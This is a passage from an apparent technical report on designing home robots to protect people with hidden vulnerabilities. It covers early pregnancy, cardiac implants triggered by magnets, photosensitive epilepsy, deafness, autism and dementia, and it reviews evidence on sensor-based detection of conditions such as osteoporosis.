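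Knocks from contact with an object, an animal or another person were the most common injuries in that study, at 27%, and are the nearest equivalent to a bump from a robot, but Virk and colleagues didn't report outcomes for them separately. Women joined the analysis only after an interview scheduled for the twelfth week, so the study covers late miscarriages and can't show what a knock does at five weeks.

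*Does violence influence early pregnancy loss?* (Nelson, Grisso and colleagues, 2002) comes closer to the visitor's situation. The researchers recruited 1,097 pregnant women at an emergency department in Philadelphia and followed them to 22 weeks; 364 miscarried. Fourteen percent of the women, about 150, reported a physical assault during that pregnancy, but the study found no relationship between violence and miscarriage. That is fairly reassuring, since many assaults must involve more force than an accidental nudge. But 150 women are too few to rule out a small effect, and the women who didn't miscarry had also come to the emergency department, so they may not resemble pregnant women in general.

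Hospital registries contain little information about minor injuries in early pregnancy. *Hospitalization of injured pregnant women* (Goldman, Ragoler and colleagues, 2025) covers 14,606 pregnant women admitted to Israeli hospitals after an injury. Of the 8,801 with a recorded stage of pregnancy, only 273 (3.1%) were in the first trimester. Their injuries were also worse, with 36% scoring above the lowest level on the injury scale, compared with 8 to 9% of women later in pregnancy. Most women who have a minor knock in early pregnancy probably never enter such a registry, some because they don't know they are pregnant.

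Nobody knows whether physical trauma makes birth defects more likely. MotherToBaby's *physical trauma*, a fact sheet for pregnant women, cites a study of 62 women who had car accidents in the first three months of pregnancy, which found no increase in birth defects. About 3% of babies have a birth defect, so 62 births would normally include about two cases. Even if accidents doubled the risk, there would be only about four, which could easily be chance.

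The evidence that light contact harms an early pregnancy is therefore weak. None of these studies measured the effect of a light touch or push, and the anatomy gives little reason to expect one. On this evidence, the visitor doesn't need a gentler contact limit than other healthy women her age, though the robot still needs to avoid knocking her down the stairs, as it does with anyone.

### How the risk from a blow grows later

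After the first trimester, the uterus rises out of the pelvis, which had protected it. The placenta, which supplies the fetus with oxygen, is attached to the wall of the uterus but is less elastic than the wall. A hard blow or a sudden stop can deform the wall and shear the placenta away from it, an injury called placental abruption. *Trauma and pregnancy* (2023) places abruption in the second half of pregnancy and reports it in 40% of car accidents that severely injure a pregnant woman and in 3% of cases of less severe abdominal trauma. In car crashes, abruption accounts for 50 to 70% of the bad outcomes for the fetus, according to *Prediction of Placental Abruption of Pregnant Women Drivers with Various Collision Velocities*.

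Falls that put pregnant women in hospital also happen mostly late in pregnancy. In *Pregnancy outcomes following hospitalisation for a fall in Washington State*, 79.3% of the women were in the third trimester and 9.4% in the first. Women admitted after a fall were 4.4 times as likely to go into labour early, but these were serious falls, and nearly half the women had broken a bone. Milder injuries appear to have milder effects. *The impact of minor trauma during pregnancy* compared 388 women who had minor injuries with 2,528 who didn't, and found that the injured women gave birth slightly earlier.

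Some widely repeated figures make minor injuries look more dangerous. *Initial Imaging of Pregnant Patients in the Trauma Bay* puts the rate of fetal loss at 50% after major trauma and 1 to 5% after minor trauma. Virk and colleagues cite estimates that 90% of injuries during pregnancy are minor, and that minor injuries account for 60 to 70% of fetal losses. These figures can't all be true of the same group of women. Among 1,000 injured women, 900 minor injuries would lead to at most 45 losses and 100 major ones to 50, so minor injuries would account for at most 47% of the losses.

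The 1 to 5% figure is not the chance that a bump from a robot ends a pregnancy, because some of those pregnancies would have ended anyway and most of the injuries sent the woman to hospital. In *Trauma in Pregnancy* (Linde, Pisaniello and colleagues, 2026), two of the 402 patients lost the fetus because of the injury, although 60% had been in a vehicle crash. The researchers could trace the outcome of only 215 of the pregnancies, so the true number may be higher.

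The danger from a blow grows as the pregnancy becomes easier to see, so a robot that recognised a woman in her third trimester and moved more cautiously around her would be responding to a real increase in risk. The middle of pregnancy is more difficult, because at 15 weeks the uterus has begun to leave the pelvis but a loose jumper may still hide the pregnancy completely. South Australia's trauma centres call out a special team for injured women who are more than 20 weeks pregnant, but staff there can ask a woman how far along she is.

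### Radiation, heat and chemicals

Radiation, high body temperature and some chemicals can do the most damage before anyone can see the pregnancy. Most organs form between about weeks 5 and 10. Branum and Ahrens note that the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, is closing between five and six weeks, about when the average woman learns she is pregnant. A tube that doesn't close properly can cause spina bifida, which leaves part of the spine open. The 23% of women who find out at seven weeks or later learn too late to avoid exposures that interfere with the tube's closing.

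Ionising radiation, such as X-rays, has enough energy to break molecules inside cells. In the first two weeks after conception, a high dose can end the pregnancy. During organ formation it can cause malformations, and between about 10 and 17 weeks it can impair brain growth. Doctors generally don't expect these effects below about 50 to 100 milligrays, a unit of the energy tissue absorbs, though lower doses may slightly raise the child's later risk of cancer. A chest X-ray gives the uterus less than 0.01 milligrays, while a CT scan of the pelvis can give it 10 to 50. Hospital staff ask about pregnancy before many X-rays. A home robot doesn't need to emit X-rays, so this hazard mainly applies to medical and security scanners.

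Heat is more relevant in a home. Observational studies have linked a body temperature above about 39°C in the early weeks of pregnancy, whether from a fever or a hot tub, to neural tube defects. Some of the effect of fever may come from the underlying infection. Touching a warm robot arm doesn't pose a comparable risk because it heats only a patch of skin. A robot that runs baths or controls a sauna could raise a person's core temperature, and its maker could cap the heat and duration for every user.

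The risk from a chemical depends on the substance and the dose. Isotretinoin, a drug for severe acne, can cause serious birth defects if a woman takes it in early pregnancy, and so can some drugs for epilepsy and arthritis. Heavy exposure to lead or certain solvents is also dangerous. These risks matter for a robot that hands out medicines or sprays cleaning products, even if it never touches anyone.

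The visitor can't disclose a pregnancy she doesn't know about, so a limit on these exposures that depends on her answer would fail in the weeks when she needs it most. Capping the bath temperature for every visitor protects her whether or not she knows she is pregnant.

### How a magnet changes what a cardiac implant does

The man does know about his implant. US doctors fit more than 225,000 pacemakers and 130,000 defibrillators a year, according to *Interference by Modern Smartphones and Accessories with Cardiac Pacemakers and Defibrillators*. The implant is a sealed case containing a battery and circuits, usually under the skin below the collarbone. In most models, wires called leads carry the heart's electrical signals to the implant and the implant's pulses back to the heart.

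Most of these implants also contain a switch that responds to magnets. *High-Fidelity 3D Stray Magnetic Field Mapping of Smartphones* lists several designs, including the reed switch, whose metal contacts move in a magnetic field, and electronic sensors with no moving parts. A field of about 10 gauss, roughly 20 times the Earth's, is enough to trigger the most sensitive switches. The implant then enters magnet mode, whose effect depends on the type of implant.

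A pacemaker normally monitors the heart and sends a pulse only when the heart misses a beat. In magnet mode it sends pulses at a fixed rate, whatever the heart is doing. This is useful during surgery, when electrical instruments could disrupt the monitoring, but at other times the pulses can compete with the heart's own beats. This may be uncomfortable, and a pulse that arrives while the heart muscle is recovering from a beat can occasionally set off a dangerous rhythm.

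The man's defibrillator would continue any ordinary pacing, and he would feel nothing wrong. He would come to harm only if a dangerously fast rhythm began while the magnet was close, because the defibrillator wouldn't treat it. Suppose he has one dangerous episode a year and spends ten minutes a day with a magnet against his chest. If the two are unrelated, the chance that the episode starts during those ten minutes is 10 ÷ 1,440, or about 0.7%. This helps explain how a common kind of interference can produce few known injuries.

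Injuries may also go unrecognised. Some device models neither beep nor keep a record when they enter magnet mode (Kamitani, Miyazaki and colleagues, 2025, *Impact of magnetic fields from tablets, laptops, smartphones, and household/leisure magnets*).

### Tests with phones, tablets, watches and household magnets

Kamitani and colleagues held everyday objects against 13 models of implant from five manufacturers, then measured how close each object had to be to trigger magnet mode:

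| Object | Median distance | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Tablets and laptops | 6.5 mm | 15 mm |
| Smartphones | 5 mm | 11.3 mm |
| Household magnets | Touching | 7 mm |

No object triggered an implant from 20 millimetres or more away. The implants lay uncovered on a bench, whereas in a patient, skin and fat would keep a phone slightly further away. One of the defibrillators has no magnet mode, so no object affected it.

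A magnet's surface strength was a poor guide to how far away it could trigger an implant. A child's magnetic drawing board had the strongest surface field of all the objects, yet it triggered most of the implants only on contact. Small magnets lose strength quickly with distance, even if they grip a fridge door firmly.

Researchers at the University of Münster repeated such tests by laying two phones over 16 implants in a section of pig chest (Wegner, Korthals and colleagues, 2025, *Preventing smartphone induction of magnet mode in cardiac implantable electronic devices*). With the implants just under the skin, an iPhone 14, which has a ring of magnets for wireless charging, triggered magnet mode in seven (44%). A Google Pixel 8 Pro, which charges wirelessly without such magnets, triggered it in none. The iPhone also triggered it in none when a steel plate one millimetre thick was on its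 back, or when the implants were 3 centimetres deep, under the chest muscle.

Watches gave a similar result. Wegner, Geisendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *ECG‐Capable Smartwatches Can Induce Magnet Mode in Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*, tested eight smartwatches on 15 implants, for 120 combinations. Magnet mode came on once when the watch face was towards the implant, 36 times (30%) when the back, where the charging magnets are, was towards it, and 28 times (23%) when the watch was on its charger. When the implants were under the muscle, magnet mode came on in only 5 of 360 tests across all three arrangements. The one watch that charged through metal contacts never triggered magnet mode.

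These percentages apply when someone puts the object directly over the implant, so they aren't the chance that an owner of a phone or watch will have a problem. The risk is greater for people whose implants sit outside the upper chest. Surgeons often place a child's implant in the abdomen, where a tablet can rest against it. Kamitani and colleagues cite a Japanese survey of 2,411 abdominal implants that recorded 31 cases of magnet mode, 11 of them at school. Some newer defibrillators lie along the side of the chest, where a person might tuck a laptop under an arm or a robot might grip someone to lift them.

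### Alternating fields and car chargers

A changing magnetic field can interfere with an implant without triggering the magnet switch, by inducing a voltage in the leads. The heart signals that an implant detects are only a few thousandths of a volt, so even a small induced voltage can resemble a heartbeat. A pacemaker that counts the interference as beats may hold back pulses that the heart needs. A defibrillator may classify it as a dangerous rhythm and deliver a painful shock to a heart that is beating normally.

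Implants such as pacemakers have filters and metal cases to reduce interference, and early studies found a low risk from mobile phone signals. Japanese guidance still recommends keeping phones 15 centimetres from an implant, partly because one older type of phone caused interference at 3 centimetres. The 4G and 5G phones in the Japanese tests caused none.

Physics World's *Pacemakers, defibrillators not affected by high-power electric vehicle chargers* reports a test of chargers that had seemed a more serious concern because a larger current produces a stronger field. In the test, 130 people with cardiac implants plugged in and charged electric cars while holding the cable directly over the implant, using equipment that could supply up to 350 kilowatts. In 561 charges, no pacemaker held back a pulse, and no defibrillator detected a false rhythm that might have led to a shock.

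The study found no failures among 130 people, but the true share of patients affected could still be as high as about 2%. It included only a few of each implant model, so it could have missed a rare fault in a particular model. The researchers still advise patients not to linger beside the cable or rest it on the implant.

The result doesn't apply directly to a robot's charging dock. High-power car chargers use direct current, which produces a mostly steady field, while a wireless dock uses a rapidly alternating one. A dock uses far less power than a car charger, but an implant may be more sensitive to the dock's frequency.

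### From a phone to a robot

None of these studies tested a robot. A robot usually has permanent magnets in its electric motors, and may have others in its speakers, charging connector or magnetic gripper. Unlike a phone's magnets, a motor's magnets sit inside a steel housing that contains much of their field, and they rotate, so any field that leaks out keeps changing.

The 20-millimetre margin from the phone and tablet tests could also be badly wrong for a larger magnet. Kamitani and colleagues measured the field around a ring-shaped magnet 7 centimetres across, and summarised the readings with this formula:

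field in gauss = 613 × e^(−0.03 × distance in millimetres)

Setting the field to 10 gauss gives a distance of about 13.7 centimetres, nearly seven times the margin. Because the 0.03 is rounded, the true distance could be anywhere from about 12 to 16 centimetres. The ring's surface field, 1,000 gauss, was well within the range of the smaller household magnets. A gripper with a similar magnet could therefore trigger a sensitive implant from more than 10 centimetres away from the man's chest. Given this, the 30 centimetres that Omron specifies for the underside of its mobile platform seems less excessive.

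To find the right distance for a particular robot, its maker would have to map how far the 10-gauss boundary extends beyond the robot's outer surface, with the motors running and the gripper in each of its positions. If steel shielding or a different layout kept that boundary inside the shell, a steady field from the robot couldn't trigger the man's implant even if the robot hugged him. The robot would need separate tests for alternating fields, because the 10-gauss threshold is for the implant's magnet switch and doesn't apply to false heartbeats.

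### What machine rules require

EU law requires machine makers to warn people with medical implants. Under the Machinery Directive, if a machine is likely to emit non-ionising radiation, such as electromagnetic fields, that could harm people, the instructions must describe the radiation for operators and anyone else exposed. The directive specifically mentions people with implants. The Machinery Regulation, which replaces the directive on 20 January 2027, keeps this duty. A separate EU directive on electromagnetic fields covers employers' duties to their workers.

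ISO 13482 is the international standard for service robots outside industry and medicine. By mid-2026 a revision was awaiting formal approval. The 2024 draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, has a clause on electromagnetic interference and another on radiation. "Electromagnetic interference" can mean that outside fields make the robot malfunction, or that the robot's own fields disturb other equipment. A maker that has tested only for malfunctions in the robot doesn't know whether the robot could disturb a person's defibrillator.

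The draft's interference clause covers safe design first, then safeguards, then information for users. For a magnetic gripper, that order would mean choosing a weaker magnet or shielding it before relying on a warning in the manual. The man would probably heed such a warning in his own home, but he may never see the manual in a friend's house, where the robot might reach for his arm before anyone thinks to mention the magnet.

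## Epilepsy, hidden disabilities and responses a machine misreads

A robot's lamp, like its magnets, can harm someone the robot never touches. A light that flashes fast enough can set off a seizure in a person with photosensitive epilepsy, who may look healthy until then. During the seizure, the person can't step aside, let go of the robot's hand or answer a question. Deafness, autism and dementia can also change how a person responds to a machine, often without any visible sign.

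### How many people are sensitive to light

Epilepsy is a tendency to have repeated seizures, which are bursts of abnormal electrical activity in the brain. About 50 million people worldwide have it, or roughly 6 in every 1,000. Only a small share of them have seizures triggered by light. In *Visually sensitive seizures*, Fisher, Acharya and colleagues (2022) use English studies from the 1990s to estimate that about 1 in 4,000 people have photosensitive epilepsy. At these rates, about 1 in 25 people with epilepsy would be photosensitive.

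A person with photosensitive epilepsy is probably young. According to *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* (Jordan and Vanderheiden, 2024), photosensitivity is most common between the ages of 8 and 25, and 1.5 to 2 times as common in females as in males. A robot that judged people by their frailty would put a healthy 14-year-old girl among those who need the least protection, although she is in the group where photosensitivity is most common.

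Doctors test for photosensitivity by flashing a lamp at different rates while they record the brain's electrical activity. Estimates of the share of the general population with an abnormal response range from 0.3% to 8%, which is 12 to 320 times the share with photosensitive epilepsy, so most people with the response don't have the disease. Few people ever take the test, so someone at risk usually has no way of knowing.

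### Which flashes set off a seizure

Each flash makes many nerve cells in the visual part of the brain fire together. Most brains stop this synchronized firing from spreading, but in a photosensitive person it can grow into a seizure if enough cells are involved. The risk therefore depends on how fast the light flashes, how much its brightness changes, how much of the view it fills and what colour it is.

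Fisher and colleagues give the dangerous range as 3 to 60 flashes a second, with 15 to 20 the most likely to cause a seizure. The flashes also have to be brighter than about 20 candelas per square metre, a tenth of the brightness of white on an ordinary television, and fill at least 10 to 25% of the visual field. Deep red flashes can be dangerous even when the brightness barely changes, because they stimulate one of the eye's three types of colour receptor almost alone, without the dampening signals that the other two would add.

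Bold stripes can also provoke seizures, even without flashing. In *Visually-provoked seizures*, the newest expert advice, Fisher, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) warn designers about patterns with roughly one to eight pairs of light and dark stripes per degree of visual angle. At one metre, each pair is between about 2 and 17 millimetres wide, a range that would include many ventilation grilles. A small grille is unlikely to matter, because the pattern has to fill a large part of the view.

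### What the broadcast and web rules allow

Broadcasters follow *Guidance for the reduction of photosensitive epileptic seizures caused by television* (2023) from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Websites follow limits explained in *Understanding SC 2.3.1 Three Flashes or Below Threshold (Level A)* from the W3C, which sets web standards. Under both, a sequence fails only if it exceeds the limits on flash rate and area at the same time.

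| | Broadcast | Web |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | Three flashes in any second | Three flashes in any second |
| Area | 25% of the screen | 25% of any 10-degree circle of vision (0.006 steradians) |
| Change in brightness that counts as a flash | 20 candelas per square metre or more, if the darker image is below 160 | 10% of the screen's maximum or more, if the darker image is below 80% |
| Red | Changes to or from deep red count at any brightness | Changes to or from deep red count at any brightness |

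A steradian measures how much of the view an object fills, so the web limit on area also works for a robot. A round lamp 10 centimetres across fills 0.006 steradians at a distance of about 1.1 metres. A home robot with a lamp that size would exceed the area limit at any closer distance, including every time it handed someone a cup. The simplest solution is to limit the lamp to three flashes a second, which passes at any size.

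Jordan and Vanderheiden report how many photosensitive people would remain at risk under each limit if the other factors were at their worst. About 3% respond to a bright lamp at three flashes a second, 7% to a brightness change of 20 candelas per square metre, and 39% to flashing over a quarter of a large television. Multiplying the three gives 0.08%, close to an earlier model's estimate of 0.1% for content that meets every limit. This calculation is valid only if the factors are independent, which nobody knows because most experiments varied one factor and kept the others at their most provocative. Fisher and colleagues cite a much more cautious estimate that avoiding dangerous flashes and patterns protects at least two-thirds of those at risk. The ITU accepts that no such rule can remove the risk for the most susceptible viewers.

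The limits on flashing are needed even when users can turn it off. W3C points out that a seizure can begin before the user has time to do so. Shutting both eyes doesn't help much, because bright light passes through the eyelids. Covering one eye with a hand works better, but only someone who knows she is photosensitive would think to do it.

### The Pokémon broadcast

In December 1997, Japanese television showed an episode of *Pokémon* in which large areas of the screen alternated between red and blue 12 times a second for several seconds. Hospitals saw 685 children. More people sought medical help that evening after news programmes repeated the clip. The two colours differed in brightness by only 25 candelas per square metre. Regulators later added red flashes to their guidelines.

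*Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings* reports that 76% of the children who had seizures were having their first. If a robot had asked their parents the day before whether they had epilepsy, most would have truthfully said no.

Some of the children turned out to have epilepsy, but many may not have. Mental Floss' *When Pokémon Sent Hundreds of Viewers to the Hospital* describes a follow-up of 91 patients, of whom 25 had another convulsion within five years. HealthDay's *Epilepsy Predisposed Kids to Pokémon Seizures* says that many of those with later seizures had already been diagnosed with epilepsy, and that others developed epilepsy they would probably have had anyway. The other 66 patients had no further convulsions in that time, so their medical records might never have shown that they were vulnerable. A limit on flashing images protects them because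 it applies to every viewer, and the same approach might work for other hazards.

Rules for television don't cover everything that flashes. *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children* (Gasparini, Dainelli and colleagues, 2025) describes two nine-year-old girls who had seizures while looking at the same type of toy pen, which flashed red about 15 times a second. One had had a similar episode on a fairground ride with strobe lights, and the other had never had a seizure before. The pen came with a warning, but such warnings are often vague and easy to miss. A robot's status light could also pose this risk without being covered by the rules for television.

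According to Epilepsy Action's *Photosensitive epilepsy*, UK law requires flashing bicycle lights to flash one to four times a second, but lights made for other markets may flash faster. Fisher and colleagues report that the UK also limits flashing devices in public places to four flashes a second, and that people should not be able to see them from a staircase, where a seizure could cause a serious fall.

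### Seizures that no light causes

Limits on flashing lights do not prevent most seizures. Fisher and colleagues cite a questionnaire of 248 patients taking medicines for epilepsy, in which 17% named flickering lights as a trigger, 25% lack of sleep and 33.5% stress. More than half named no trigger. A robot that meets the flash limits may still be holding someone's arm when a seizure begins.

Suppose a woman has one seizure a month, at random times, and the robot gives her physical help for 20 minutes a day. The chance that any one seizure starts during that help is 20 ÷ 1,440, or 1.4%. The chance that at least one of her 12 seizures in a year starts during that help is about 15%.

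In a tonic-clonic seizure, the best-known kind, the person loses consciousness, stiffens, falls and jerks. First-aiders learn not to restrain them, because muscles pulling against a fixed grip can cause an injury. A robot arm that held its position rigidly could cause the same injury, so its controller would have to detect the jerking and give way. This is the right response if the person is lying on the floor, but if they are standing at the top of the stairs, it may let them fall. A designer could avoid this dilemma by having the robot give physical support only on level ground, but the person may then have a seizure on the stairs with no support.

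Quieter seizures are harder to recognise. The two girls with the pen stared without moving or responding to anyone, in one case for about three minutes, but didn't fall or jerk. A camera would have recorded a child standing still with her eyes open, much as she might while waiting for the robot to pass. Software that classified her as waiting would send the robot past her, or have it hold out a hot drink that she couldn't take.

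### Are most disabilities invisible?

Campaigns and news articles often claim that 80% of disabilities are invisible, or that 96% of people with a chronic illness have an invisible one, but neither figure seems to come from a survey that checked what a stranger could see. If the figures were right, a robot could not detect most disabilities by camera unless people chose to signal them, for instance with a Hidden Disabilities Sunflower lanyard.

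In one version of the claim, campaigners say that about three-quarters of severely disabled people have an invisible disability. The figure goes back to a US Census Bureau survey from 1994–95, which counted about 26 million people with a severe disability, 1.8 million people who used a wheelchair and 5.2 million who used a cane, crutches or a walker. If all 7 million users of these aids were severely disabled, they made up 27% of the severely disabled population, and campaigners counted the rest as having an invisible disability.

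This calculation shows that most severely disabled people in the survey didn't use a wheelchair or walking aid, but that doesn't mean their disabilities were hidden. Someone without an aid may have an obvious tremor, and someone who uses a cane may also have a hidden disability such as deafness. People also use aids on some days and not on others. The 96% figure has a similar weakness because it counts any chronic illness that doesn't require a cane or other device as invisible. About three-quarters of the people it describes also have no limits on their daily activities, so it isn't a figure for disability.

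The 80% figure usually appears as an estimate for the UK or Australia. Large national surveys ask people what they find difficult, such as walking, hearing or remembering, and don't record whether anyone else would notice. In the UK's main survey, a little under half of disabled people report a problem with mobility, and many report fatigue, breathing problems or poor mental health. These answers make it plausible that most disabled people show no sign a camera could reliably detect, but they don't support a precise percentage.

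The number of people with hidden disabilities is large, even by a rough estimate. About 16% of the world's population has a significant disability. If half of those people had no reliable visible sign of it, they would make up about 8% of the people a robot met.

### Warnings that a deaf person doesn't hear

Hearing loss is common and hard to see, especially in people who don't wear hearing aids. *Exploring the Impacts of Background Noise on Auditory Stimuli of Audio-Visual eHMIs* (2026) puts the number of deaf and hard-of-hearing people at 430 million, just over 5% of the world's population. Wood (2024), in *BCU researchers use VR to design safer driverless cars for VRUs*, gives 11 million for the UK, about one person in six. The UK proportion is presumably higher because it includes milder hearing loss.

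If a robot says "passing behind you", waits a second and then moves, a person who hears it stays still. A deaf man may step back into the robot's path, even though he is strong, alert and able to move quickly.

Much of the research on this problem concerns self-driving vehicles, which can't nod or wave to a pedestrian as a human driver can. Colley, Walch and colleagues (2019), in *Including People with Impairments from the Start*, reviewed 29 publications on how such vehicles might signal what they are about to do:

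| Type of signal | Publications |
|---|---|
| Visual only | 19 |
| Visual and sound | 7 |
| Visual and touch | 1 |
| Visual, sound and touch | 2 |

More than 65% of the publications relied on visual signals alone, which are no use to a blind pedestrian. Seven designs added sound to lights, but only three of them gave the same essential information in both forms. A wheelchair user could reliably see only 7 of the 19 visual designs, because grass or railings could hide signals near the bottom of the vehicle. Some other visual designs used text, which excludes young children and people who don't read the language. Nine of the 29 publications mentioned accessibility or impairment, but none presented a design explicitly for disabled people.

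QOSHE's *How driverless vehicles can be made safer* (2026), an essay by a researcher in the field, notes that text can be difficult for deaf people whose first language is a sign language. Speech causes problems for people with partial hearing, who may hear "I'm stopped" as "stop". That mistake would probably leave a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, but mishearing "I'm not stopping" as "stopping" could send them into the road.

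Researchers have only recently begun to test these signals with deaf people. For *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface*, Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues (2026) held focus groups with six deaf or hard-of-hearing people and six specialists. They then tested visual and sound signals in virtual reality with 32 people, half of them deaf or hard of hearing. According to QOSHE's essay, combining pulsing lights, text and speech increased pedestrians' trust and helped them make safer decisions. A virtual car can't injure anyone, so people may take more care on a real street. More trust also helps only when the signal is right, because a pedestrian who trusts a wrong signal is more likely to step into the road.

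A home robot could flash a light as well as speak, but a rapid strobe that caught the deaf man's attention could give his photosensitive daughter a seizure. One flash a second would be within the flash limits. He could still miss it if his back were turned, so the robot shouldn't treat a warning as received just because it has given one.

### Noise and touch that overwhelm some people

Many autistic people look no different from anyone else, but most respond unusually to sound, light or touch. Doctors have counted this among the signs of autism since 2013. An autistic person may find a motor's whine or a repeated beep painful when others soon stop noticing it, and may find a light hand on the shoulder unbearable.

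Contact limits don't address this, because designers usually base them on the force at which contact starts to hurt or injure a typical adult. A touch that distresses her may be far below that force. Such a touch can also lead to physical injury if she pulls away sharply while the robot is helping her down a step. She might cover her ears and run, or go still and stop answering.

A robot that treated her distress as a sign of frailty could make it worse. Moving more slowly would prolong the touch, and repeatedly asking whether she was all right would add to the noise. The robot would do better to stop talking, let go once she was steady and move away.

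Some autistic people are less sensitive than average, and may not notice a warning touch or report pain. The same person can be oversensitive to sound and undersensitive to touch, so a single "autistic" setting would be wrong for many of the people it was meant for. Turning down the robot's sounds for one person can remove a warning that a blind person in the same room needs. Quieter motors would reduce the noise without removing the warning.

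### People who do not move as the software predicts

Robots that move among people often predict where each person will go next. The software usually learns from recordings of other people, most of whom step aside when something approaches. A person with dementia or an intellectual disability may not recognise that the robot is about to move, may need longer to react, or may walk up and take hold of its arm. Many people with these conditions would step aside too, so a diagnosis would not be enough to predict how someone will move.

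A small error in timing can cause a collision. Suppose a robot travels at 0.8 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. It needs 0.8² ÷ (2 × 1), or 0.32 metres, to stop. When it is one metre from a woman with dementia, its software predicts that she will step aside, so it continues at the same speed for a second. She doesn't move. The robot is now 0.2 metres away, and even with its brakes fully on, it hits her at about 0.5 metres per second.

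If the robot had braked at once, it would have stopped 0.68 metres from her. It could also have waited a little, as long as it started braking at least 0.32 metres from her, plus a margin in case she stepped forward. A robot that follows this rule will sometimes stop for people who were about to move and will take longer to cross a busy room, but its safety won't depend on whether anyone understands what it is doing.

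Spoken instructions aren't a reliable backup. Someone who doesn't understand "please step back" may stay where she is or come closer to hear better. If the robot repeats the instruction more loudly, it may frighten her.

### Two ways to misjudge a person

The chance that the robot injures someone depends on two things:

risk = chance that the robot hits the person × chance that the knock injures them

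Bone strength affects the second chance, while hearing, attention and understanding affect the first. The invented figures below show how they combine over 100,000 occasions on which the robot approaches someone after a spoken warning:

| Person | Robot hits them | Knock injures them | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical adult | 2% | 1 in 1,000 | 2 |
| Woman with osteoporosis | 2% | 3 in 1,000 | 6 |
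| Deaf man | 20% | 1 in 1,000 | 20 |
| Woman with dementia and osteoporosis | 20% | 3 in 1,000 | 60 |

In this example, the deaf man is at greater risk than the woman with osteoporosis, although his bones are as strong as a typical adult's. Even a scanner that measured bones perfectly would wrongly rank her as the one at greater risk. If he also looked young and fit, a scheme that loosened its limits for robust people would let the robot approach him faster, giving him less time to notice it.

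## Testing what sensors can and cannot detect

No home robot carries a scanner that measures bones. But a designer shouldn't write off a condition just because people can't see it, since software can find patterns in a pulse or a walk that no observer would notice. A report that some program "detects" the condition isn't enough either. It is better to ask four questions about each condition, in this order:

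1. What physical signal does the condition produce?
2. Which sensor can measure that signal?
3. Does a machine in a room or street have that sensor, and can it get close enough for long enough?
4. What sensitivity and specificity has the sensor achieved among people like those the machine will meet?

A laboratory can measure the effect of the neighbour's apixaban on clotting in a blood sample. A home robot doesn't take blood, so direct detection fails at the third question. The robot could still look for something that often accompanies the drug, such as old age or an irregular pulse. Such a proxy may be easy to measure, but the designer has to know how often it is wrong.

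### BOSCOS, a bone scanner for car seats

In 2005, a British project called BOSCOS ("bone scanning for occupant safety") tried to build a bone scanner into a car. A seat belt that safely holds a driver with strong bones can break the ribs of a driver with weaker bones. The project, funded by the UK Department for Transport, aimed to measure each occupant's bones and soften the belt and airbag for people who needed it.

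In *Development and Assessment of a Bone Scanning Device to Enhance Restraint Performance*, Hardy, Watson and colleagues rejected X-rays because of the radiation, and rejected magnetic resonance imaging because the machine wouldn't fit in a car. They used ultrasound, which travels faster through good bone than through poor bone. Their prototype held the index finger between two transducers and measured the speed of a pulse travelling from one to the other. They chose the finger because it is easy to reach and usually bare.

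The researchers first measured 295 volunteers with a commercial finger scanner, and found a correlation of 0.53 between its readings and age. They then used the prototype on 102 people aged 24 to 85, all but seven of them women. Here the correlation was −0.60, meaning that sound tended to travel more slowly in older people's fingers. The best-fitting line was:

speed in metres per second = 4,605 − 9.16 × age

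This gives a speed of about 4,101 for a 55-year-old and 3,918 for a 75-year-old. Age accounted for 36% of the variation in speed. This suggests that the scanner was measuring something about bone, but a driving licence would be a simpler way for a car to get a driver's age.

The condition of the rest of the skeleton was harder to predict. The team judged it by combining hospital X-ray scans with established ultrasound scans. Ultrasound, weight and age together explained at most 50% of the variation in bone status, so the typical error was still at least √(1 − 0.5), or 71%, of the error from assuming that everyone has average bones.

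*BOSCOS*, a companion paper by Hardy, Watson and colleagues, reports an AUC of 0.73 to 0.80 for the prototype and calls its diagnostic ability moderate. The age-and-weight rule for osteoporosis, which uses no scanner, had an AUC of 0.72 for low bone density at any hip or spine site. That figure came from women aged 50 to 64, and age is less informative within that range than between 24 and 85. The ultrasound may therefore have added very little.

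A test on bone itself gave a similar result. Researchers used a commercial scanner to measure the speed of sound in the fingers of 28 patients who had just had hip surgery, then crushed samples of the bone that the surgeons had removed. The correlation with crushing strength was 0.40 for the speed of sound and −0.39 for age, so the scan predicted bone strength barely better than age did.

The project had also considered a personal card or a button transponder that would give the car the holder's details. A card could have carried the result of a hospital scan, which is more accurate than the finger scan. Hardy and colleagues rejected both the card and the transponder because they saw "considerable opportunity for misuse" and for wrong settings. A driver who borrowed a car with someone else's card in it could get the wrong belt tension. The team wanted a system that would ideally work without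 any action by the occupant, but their prototype still needed the occupant to place a finger between its transducers.

In computer simulations, cutting the belt's maximum force from 6,000 to 2,000 newtons reduced an index of chest injury from 0.46 to 0.35 in a crash at 28 kilometres per hour but raised it from 0.73 to 0.97 at 45, so a wrong setting can make chest injuries worse. Hardy and colleagues estimated that softer belts in low-speed crashes would reduce the cost of the chest injuries they studied by 20%. They assumed that every woman over 50 and every man over 60 would have a softer belt. They used no scan results, so a car given only an occupant's age and sex could have achieved the same saving. Adaptive belts now on sale adjust to an occupant's build and position rather than to a bone scan.

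### Osteoporosis from X-rays and medical records

Software has improved much since 2005, but it still can't detect a signal that is missing from its input. In *An interpretable deep concatenated architecture for osteoporosis detection using enhanced knee radiographs*, Kaur, Singh and colleagues (2026) report training a neural network to recognise osteoporosis in knee X-rays with 96.5% accuracy. They used a public collection of 744 images, half of which showed osteoporosis.

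The reported F1 score of 89.5%, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged cases that are correct, doesn't fit the reported accuracy of 96.5%. In a collection where half the cases are diseased, that accuracy would give an F1 score of at least 96%, while an F1 score of 89.5% would imply an accuracy of about 88 to 91%. Even the lower accuracy could be useful to a clinic that already has the X-ray, but a robot's camera records only light that has bounced off skin and clothing.

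Medical records are another possible input and don't require a scanner. In *A machine learning tool for predicting newly diagnosed osteoporosis in primary healthcare*, Wändell, Carlsson and colleagues (2025) used three years of records from Stockholm to identify people who were then diagnosed with osteoporosis. Among women aged 40 to 65, their model had a sensitivity of 82.2% and a specificity of 87.3%. Age contributed little to the predictions because the researchers had matched each patient with up to ten people of the same sex and age.

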